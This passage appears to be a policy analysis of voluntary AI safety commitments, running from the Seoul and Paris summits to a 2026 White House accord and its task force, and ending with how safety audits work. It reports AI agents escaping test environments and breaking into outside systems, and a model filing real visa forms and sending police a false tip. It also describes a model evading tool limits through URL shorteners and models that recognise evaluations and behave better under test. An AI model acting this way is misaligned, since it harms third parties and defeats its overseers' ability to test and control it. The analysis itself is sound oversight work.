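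The case against xAI is stronger because it had made a more specific promise of its own. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing those results. xAI published the card in August. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft framework's thresholds for cyberattack ability. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published a month after the release, but kept other numerical limits, such as how often a model could answer forbidden questions.

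### Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul companies' deadline fell on the opening day of the Paris summit, where it received little attention. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, described discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies and researchers presented safety frameworks in nearby hotels, while the official program focused more on investment, including €109 billion in private money for AI in France.

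According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that Britain thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with national security, and that Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The companies' earlier joint safety promise had just come due, and they did not make a new one.

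Governments also had a deadline in Paris. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union had set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Common thresholds would have stopped each company from choosing its own, but the governments produced none. Bengio's panel did deliver the full report they expected by then. The panel had a chair, a staff and a defined product, whereas nobody in particular was responsible for the thresholds. Deadlines seem to help mainly when a particular person or company is responsible for meeting them.

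India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and shifted the emphasis to AI's economic benefits, especially for poorer countries. Companies there promised to share anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published large studies in 2025 of how people used their products, so they had to do little more to keep the first promise. Neither promise concerned catastrophic risk or had a deadline like Seoul's.

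### The Paris Call

Safety returned to the agenda after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The list of signers changed within a day. On the day of the meeting, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and said others could still join. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries. It listed nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese developer Sakana AI was on the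 first list but not the second.

The United States did not sign the Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. China, the other leading country in AI, was also absent from the list, as were Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits outside testers would not have to change anything. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further in September, when each committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access.

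The most concrete promise was to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. This addresses a real problem, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test in July. But the promise covers only operations the developer controls. A shutdown would not reach copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, and it might come too late for agents that had already broken into another company.

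Governments and companies also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive results, and to create a public repository for them. That could make models much easier to compare, but the Call does not assign anyone to design the format or run the repository. The signers also committed to sharing information about serious incidents and to early warning systems. They wanted to strengthen existing reporting arrangements but left open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

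The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported. It is too early to know what the signers will do, but grading them in November 2027 would be harder than it was for The Midas Project to grade companies in 2025. The Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Mistral signed both, joining the Call 21 months after it missed the Seoul deadline.

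### The Partnership on AI

Unlike summits, which last a few days, industry forums can follow up on a promise for years. Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the oldest of the main forums, the Partnership on AI, in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The partnership now has more than 100 members, including universities, news organizations and advocacy groups.

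Its main products are guidelines. In 2023 it published one set on AI-generated audio and video and another on releasing powerful models safely. OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and others endorsed the first set, and supporters published case studies of how they had applied it. The case studies show that members used the guidelines in some decisions, but the companies wrote the studies themselves and chose the examples.

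The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. The Partnership's broad membership included critics but gave them no power over the companies. Access Now was only one group, and it resigned before the 2023 guidelines, but its judgment drew on its experience as a member.

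### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower membership, with no advocacy groups or universities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after they signed the White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Forum has published technical reports on writing and carrying out safety frameworks, partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The public cannot see what they have shared, and the Forum's head has told Congress that antitrust concerns limit what members discuss.

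Its members have a better record than other companies. Wang and colleagues found that the six members had the six highest scores on the 2023 White House commitments. All six also published a framework by the Seoul deadline, compared with three of the other ten original signers.

The Forum may not be the cause. Its members are among the largest developers, with the most safety staff, and three of them had frameworks before Seoul. All six were among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum, scored far lower and had not published a framework by December 2025. Not being a member might explain this result, but Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's leaders and most of its staff in March 2024 would explain it just as well.

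The Forum's technical reports probably helped Amazon, Meta and Microsoft write their frameworks. The Forum is less likely to have made any member accept a limit it opposed, because four of its six members have since weakened their pledges to pause.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large democratic economies, began its Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October, it published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions on matters such as testing, security and incident reporting. At first, companies had no common way to show they were following it.

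In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on policy, gave companies a standard questionnaire about how they manage risks and asked for the first answers by 15 April. It published 20 reports a week after the deadline. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with several Japanese companies, but Meta and xAI did not.

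The OECD questionnaire improves on the Seoul commitments in two ways. Every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare them directly, and the OECD asks participants to update their reports, so readers can see whether the answers change. But the questionnaire does not require companies to set a danger threshold or stop at one, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Companies can also decline to take part, as they can with any of these forums, though several American states have since made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

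## The September 2026 White House meeting and the accord it produced

Under the accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, each company is supposed to have an outsider examine its safety controls. Nobody had the job of checking compliance with the 2023 White House commitments, and the OECD does not check companies' answers to its questionnaire. The accord is only about a page long, and its effect depends heavily on words the signers did not define.

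### Who was at the lunch

Besides Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Bezos, the guests included Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Trump posted a seating chart with Huang on his right and Musk on his left, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Read the deal* (2026). Several Cabinet members also attended. Johnson is the only member of Congress whom news reports place at the table.

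Altman, the most notable absentee, was giving the keynote at OpenAI's DevDay conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Brockman signed for the company. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, it had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The accord did not require OpenAI to do either.

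Amazon, which Bezos founded but no longer runs, did not sign the accord, and neither did Microsoft. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, so a general dislike of voluntary promises does not explain why they did not sign.

### How the text came out

Johnson spoke to reporters in the White House driveway after the lunch, and Trump joined him moments later. Roll Call reported that the White House released the agreement's text later that day, so the reporters probably had to ask about it without having read it.

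It is not clear who drafted the accord. Johnson described it as a statement "on behalf of the industry", and it opens with the companies' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had said much the same two weeks earlier, when he declined to join the call for a slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked for shared limits. The similarity does not show that Meta wrote the accord, but companies that opposed a common pace gave up little by signing it.

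Some reports call the document by its title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while others call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that here it just means AI. Trump's order on the new term came out the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

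Reports also differ on which company Musk signed for. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes the accord at length, lists the signers as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) identifies Musk with SpaceX, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) also lists SpaceX among the six companies. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so both names refer to the same AI business. The difference could matter for the accord's requirement of a board committee, because SpaceX's directors are also responsible for rockets and satellites.

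### What the participants said afterwards

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as CBS News reported, "almost like a constitution". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He also suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement, but the accord's four layers of controls include neither the committee nor the overseer.

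Trump also said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex, but the accord he had just signed relies on outsiders to examine how companies control their models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

The accord was consistent with Trump's existing position. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. Vice President Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

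Johnson said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and go on deliberating. He thought technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. Detailed rules could also become outdated, but Congress could still pass a law that tells an agency to keep them up to date.

Zuckerberg stressed that every company's board would independently review the auditors' reports. He told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Basu attributes the phrase "a start" to Amodei, while Duball quotes Zuckerberg using it, and both may have said it.

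Huang said the developers were "moving together as one", a phrase that could hurt the defense in the subscribers' antitrust suit. Amodei was the most reserved. He said AI had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion", which suggests he did not think the accord had settled the matter.

### Internal controls

The accord's first layer consists of "robust internal controls". Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to watch for. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

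A company could satisfy the monitoring requirement with a small set of tests, since the accord sets no minimum for their number or difficulty. It might measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a nerve agent, for instance, but the accord would not require it to act on any result. The accord's examples omit nuclear weapons and AI systems that improve other AI systems, which worry Amodei most. The phrase "areas like" leaves room for them, but a company that ignored both would not clearly be breaking its commitment.

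The clause on hacking is much stricter. It followed a series of break-ins, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Half of the signers had therefore recently failed to do what they were now promising. Because the clause uses the word "ensure", another break-in by an escaped agent would be hard to reconcile with it.

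The meaning of "unintended" is still somewhat open to argument. Security firms use AI agents to break into systems with the owners' permission, which the clause presumably allows. But a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank also intends the result. The clause covers escaped agents either way, but it covers criminal misuse only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer rather than by the user.

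### The internal checking team

The second layer requires a company to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. The accord later mentions internal auditors separately from the teams operating the controls, so this internal team should probably not include the people who operate them.

Large companies, especially banks, often organize risk management in a similar way. Staff who run the business also run its controls, while separate staff check their work and can report serious problems to the board. The arrangement works badly if the managers being checked decide the checkers' pay and promotion. A signer could put a small team under the executive in charge of product launches and still comply with the accord.

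The meaning of "empower" is also unclear. It might mean permission to read security logs or authority to stop a training run. The difference is relevant to a New York Times report published on the day of the lunch, which said OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks.

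If the report is right, OpenAI already had employees who could see the problem but lacked the power to make executives act on it. A team that could investigate and complain, but not delay a model, would have had the same difficulty.

### The outside auditor

The third layer is an independent "external auditor or evaluator" that assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

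Under that wording, the auditor compares a company's controls with the company's own plans for them. If a company plans to review its agents' network activity once a week, the auditor could confirm that the reviews took place and issue a favorable report, even though an escaped agent could do great damage in seven days. Financial auditors distinguish between a control that is badly designed and one that is well designed but does not work in practice. The second problem is the only one the accord clearly covers.

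Certification has a similar limit. On the day of the lunch, Senator Tillis suggested that AI companies might have a certification like the international standards for quality management. That kind of certificate shows that a factory follows an accepted system for managing quality, but it does not guarantee that the factory's products are good.

The accord lets a company choose either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", but a company needs both because they usually do different work. An auditor examines records, interviews staff and checks a sample of past incidents. This might confirm that the developer's monitoring works without showing what the model can do. An evaluator, such as METR, tests the models themselves. It might find that a model can break into a bank's systems but not learn whether the developer would notice an attempt.

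The signers also did not define "independent". The rules for financial audits show what a definition could include. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, barred a public company's auditor from also keeping the company's books or selling it several other services. The partner leading the audit must step aside after five years. Independent directors, not executives, hire the auditor, and the Act created an oversight board to inspect auditing firms.

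The accord has no comparable rules. An AI developer could hire a firm that earned most of its income from that developer, limit what the firm looked at and replace it after a critical report. The accord sets no minimum level of access and no schedule for repeating the assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised more in September, when they agreed to give evaluators ongoing access.

### The board committee

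In the fourth layer, an "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee must also make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This gives the auditor someone to report to other than the executives whose work is under review. It also makes it harder for directors to claim they weren't told about a danger. But a company could comply by adding AI safety to the work of an existing committee that meets a few times a year. The accord does not require any director to know about AI or give the committee explicit authority to stop a release.

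OpenAI had already gone further in September 2024, when it set up an independent board committee on safety with authority to delay new models, but the Hugging Face break-in still happened. The committee may never have heard the internal warnings, in which case the accord's reporting duties might have helped. If it did hear them, having such a committee is weaker protection than the accord implies.

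Independence is also hard to achieve at a company that one person controls. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so even directors with no business ties to him may hesitate to overrule him on an important model.

The committee does affect directors' exposure to shareholder lawsuits, although the accord does not mention this. Several of the signers are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor a company's central risks or who knowingly ignore warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. Creating a safety committee gives an AI company's directors a better defense against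 the claim that they failed to monitor risks. But if an auditor warns the committee in writing and its members do nothing, they are more exposed to the claim that they knowingly ignored a warning.

These suits are hard to win, and they protect shareholders rather than the public. Still, a written audit report could cause more legal trouble for directors than anything in the accord.

### Common standards and later law

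The signers also promised to hold regular meetings and work out shared safety standards, according to Mascellino. At these meetings, they could define what the accord leaves open, such as what makes an auditor independent or how often to conduct assessments. The meetings also carry more antitrust risk than the four layers, which each company can adopt alone.

According to the accord, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signers committed to the steps whether or not that happens. Basu thinks this preserves the possibility of a tougher federal regime. But the sentence refers only to "these steps", so a law codifying all of them could consist of controls, audits and a board committee, with no limits on the models themselves.

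Even a law that narrow would matter, because it would let a regulator fine a company that skipped its audit. To write it, Congress would have to define "robust" and "independent," which the companies have so far avoided doing.

### What the accord leaves out

Several measures that officials, researchers or the companies themselves had already proposed do not appear in the accord:

- **Capability thresholds.** No level of danger requires a company to add safeguards, hold back a model or stop training it.
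- **Government testing before release.** The federal testing center has separate voluntary agreements with some of the signers, but the accord gives it no role.
- **Deadlines.** The companies promised to resolve problems promptly but set no dates for hiring auditors or forming committees. They agreed on dates later.
- **Penalties.** A company that breaks its promise does not face a fine or even expulsion from the group.
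- **Public reporting.** Companies do not have to publish their auditors' findings or disclose safety incidents.
- **A limit on speed.** The companies can develop new models as fast as they like.
- **A definition of "frontier model".** Nvidia signed, but it is mainly a chip company, and it could argue that few of its own models are advanced enough to count.

Five of the six signers, all except Nvidia, already had thresholds in their safety frameworks, so a lack of preparation does not easily explain why the accord has none. The five could have promised the President that they would keep their existing thresholds. But four of them had since weakened their pledges to pause, and a new promise might have reopened an issue they had recently settled in their own favor.

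The accord also does not provide for international coordination. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said after the lunch that he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead. Since the accord also sets no shared limit on pace, it contains only a weaker form of the first step in Amodei's September plan, outside evaluation.

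### Comparison with the 2023 commitments

The Biden administration presented its agreement as a way to ensure that AI products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). It too left some difficult decisions unresolved. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but gave no details on how they would decide. Meta was already letting people download some of its best models, while most of the others were more reluctant.

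| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 6, of which only xAI had not signed in 2023 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests by staff and outside experts | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Work for outsiders | Testing models and reporting flaws | Assessing whether controls work as intended |
| Board of directors | No role | An independent committee receives reports |
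| Public information | A report on each significant new model | None required |
| Model weights | Protection from theft | Not mentioned |
| Government | Receives information about risks | No role |
| Future law | Companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation replaced them | Law "may make sense" over time |
| Deadlines and penalties | None | None |

The accord is better than the 2023 commitments on how a company manages safety internally, because the commitments did not provide for anyone to check whether a control worked or to tell a director when it did not. However, the commitments let people outside the company learn more than the accord does, which is why Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments.

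A similar study of the accord would have much less evidence to use. Researchers could check whether a company had named an auditor and created a board committee, if the company announced them, but they could not tell from public documents whether the auditor had found serious problems. Five of the six signers are still committed to reporting on important new models, since nobody has revoked the 2023 commitments, but the accord does not connect those reports with the audits.

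### How others judged the accord

The people who praised the accord on the day all had a stake in it. Basu wrote that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and the accord let him respond to public alarm without a law he opposed. Sacks, who advises Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the President's leadership. The companies needed investors' confidence. Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

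Trump's phrase "morally binding" works best for the clear parts of the accord. If a company has no outside auditor, or if its agents break into another hospital or bank, anyone can see that it has broken its promise. A moral obligation to have "robust" controls is much weaker, because a company can sincerely believe its controls are robust until they fail. The comparison with a constitution is hard to defend, because a constitution sets up institutions and limits their powers, while the accord creates no institution outside the companies.

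The libertarian Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favors less regulation, welcomed the accord with reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. The accord's text supports both points. It names the people who should check a company's safety work, which is a reasonable start for a standard, but two companies could follow it faithfully and have very different levels of safety.

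*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) is more critical, arguing that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tom Wheeler, who led the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, published it at the Brookings Institution, and its argument goes against the interests of two Brookings donors, Google and Meta. The argument is largely correct, since each company decides what its controls are for and chooses the auditor who checks them. The main exception is the promise about hacking, because a company cannot lower that standard just by rewriting its own plans.

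Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thought voluntary promises were the wrong tool. Pascal told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm from AI was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers. The accord does none of these things. It creates no new right to sue and does not protect a company that slows down for safety from rivals that do not.

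"Only" is too strong, though. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program appears to have cut accidents substantially without a new law, although it did not reduce pollution. Liability and the accord could also support each other. If an injured company sued an AI developer, its lawyers could demand the audit reports, and any warning in them that executives had ignored would be strong evidence of carelessness. A developer might therefore ask its auditor to put as little as possible in writing, but a law requiring audits could prevent this by specifying what the reports must contain.

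In Fortune, the auditing executive Avani Desai took up the narrower question of who counts as an independent assessor. Auditing firms have a commercial interest in the answer, because a definition based on their professional rules would bring them new business. But the accord's wording does leave the question open, since a large accounting firm, a nonprofit research group and a consultancy founded by a developer's former employees might all qualify.

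A strict definition of independence, however, could leave developers with auditors who do not understand the models if it excluded everyone with ties to the companies that build them. Few people can evaluate frontier models well, and many of them have worked for those companies or depend on them for access. A workable rule might allow past employment but require assessors to disclose it, ban them from holding shares in the developer, and have the board committee rather than management hire and dismiss them. The signers could adopt all of this at their regular meetings without amending the accord.

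## How the accord is being carried out

The accord leaves some questions open, and it gave nobody in government the job of making the signers settle them. On 4 October 2026, five days after the lunch, Trump announced a federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which has since taken on that job.

### The task force and its 120 days

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to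 lead a new federal* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies.

The list of people consulted is much broader than the guest list on 29 September, but they do not get a vote. The task force's exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act depends on only federal employees voting, and Sacks could complicate it. If he has a vote but a looser tie to the government than a federal employee, outsiders would have an argument for access.

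The task force has to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton, its chairman, told the Wall Street Journal that it would also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). He took this position before the study of the risks began.

The task force has 120 days to finish its report. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the count started on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027, though counting from Trump's announcement would give 1 February. The White House's account of the meeting, summarized in Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), described the task force itself as established for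 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, the body that oversees the accord may cease to exist in February.

### The first directive

The task force issued its first directive on 9 October, six days before it adopted a charter. In late September, Anthropic had discovered that its models had misused government and other systems. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked or compromised the department's systems. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports these details and prints the task force's statement in full.

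The statement told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with federal and state police. It called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the statement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The statement cites no law, however, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not specify penalties or how officials would enforce it. It refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, presumably the accord, but the accord contains no promise to report incidents to the government. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to submit reports under the Defense Production Act. Trump could use the same law, but the task force did not invoke it. Companies still have practical reasons to comply, because the officials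 asking for reports help run agencies that buy AI and investigate businesses.

The directive also leaves "incident" and "immediately" undefined. Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October, at least a week after it discovered the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the day after that, sorts the behavior into four kinds:

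- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using services that shorten web addresses to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages.

Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. A regulator would probably want to hear about every incident as serious as those earlier ones. Reporting every shortened web address could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, but if each company decides what is trivial, the government will learn only about the cases that company considers serious.

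Another problem is how much to tell the public. The task force demanded "full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies but did not name them publicly, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both positions are reasonable when a server has an unfixed flaw, and a written rule could reconcile them by delaying publication until the flaw is fixed.

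### The October meeting and the science council

At the 15 October meeting, the task force began to turn the directive into a procedure. Michael is to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for warning the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Users constantly find new ones, so the protocol will need a threshold for reporting these too. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a separate working group on carrying out the accord.

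*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. So less than a week after telling companies that reporting was "not optional", the task force had taken no reported step toward making it a legal duty.

The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Sacks will lead the study.

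The heads of two companies that signed the accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, sit on that council. Trump named them in March 2026, along with Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Amodei, Altman and Musk were not on the list. Zuckerberg and Huang know the technology well, but both had rejected a common slowdown, as had Sacks. The council is now to advise on whether developers can control their models and who should answer for failures.

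The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires public meetings and minutes, applies to the council because most of its members come from outside government. But a subcommittee that reports to the full council can usually draft in private, so the public may see little of how Sacks's study reaches its conclusions.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord's first dates were set on 3 December, when Clayton, the three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met representatives of the six signers. The table draws on an account by Stan and on The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

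| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large it is, and whether it can delay a model |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline can run |
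| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether a company that misses the date has broken a promise |

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The Seoul summit supports that view, since most companies that had promised a named document by a fixed date produced one, though it was often weak. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. The pledges remain voluntary, so a company that doesn't answer will face questions from journalists but no fine.

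Companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. Hiring early could help if the auditor points out gaps while a company is still writing its standards. But an auditor that helps write them will later be judging some of its own work, which accounting rules are meant to prevent. The board committees are also due to meet by the day the standards take effect, so they will probably have no audit findings to consider in their first reviews.

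The controls must monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas", but the companies have not agreed on what counts as a critical area. A company could include AI that improves other AI, or the handling of users' personal data, or it could keep to the three examples in the accord.

Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that companies left to themselves would measure three things: whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work, and how controllable it is. National security officials might worry more about models that can produce classified insights, and civil society groups about models that leak personal information. Nguyen expects Clayton to implicitly approve the companies forming a self-regulatory organization,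 an industry body that sets rules for its members. Clayton oversaw one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Nguyen would open the AI body to government laboratories, public interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier models. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to an official chosen by the task force. That would fix part of the problem with the September guest list. But FINRA gets much of its power from law. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, the SEC approves its rules, and it can fine or expel members. An AI body created by agreement could not make Microsoft or a Chinese developer join, and its standards would lack the protection from antitrust suits that official approval can bring.

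At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently found in cryptography, and repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The accord barely mentions using regular contact for such discussions.

### How a safety audit works

An audit begins with **criteria**, the written standard the auditor judges the company against. Under the accord, each company writes its own. Auditing firms already certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but like the factory certificates Tillis had in mind, it covers management and not the product. If the criteria are vague, two competent auditors could look at the same logs and disagree on whether the company had passed.

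The auditor then needs access to the company's models, records and staff. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send prompts to a model will miss problems that one with access to its weights, training records and internal test results could find. To check the accord's controls, an auditor would also need security logs, past incident reports and private interviews with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. Under the December deadlines, a company could hire an auditor for any of these levels or for something weaker.

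Most evidence comes from samples, which can miss a fault. Suppose a safety filter fails randomly on 1 percent of conversations. An auditor who checks 60 conversations has a 55 percent chance of finding no failures (0.99 to the 60th power). Checking 300 would reduce that chance to about 5 percent.

Larger samples do not help if the auditor is not looking where the fault lies. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who sampled only customers' conversations would have missed this. To catch it, an auditor would need to list every route by which people reach a model and check that the filter runs on each one. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic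 harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Another weakness of testing the model itself is that the model may recognize the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass and still cause trouble in use, so records of what it did during ordinary work are a useful check.

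The auditor then gives an **opinion**, based on the evidence, that the company met the criteria, met them with exceptions, or failed them. The auditor can also decline to give an opinion if the company withheld too much information. Technology companies already buy security audits of this kind to reassure customers. A "Type 1" report covers whether controls are well designed on a particular date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

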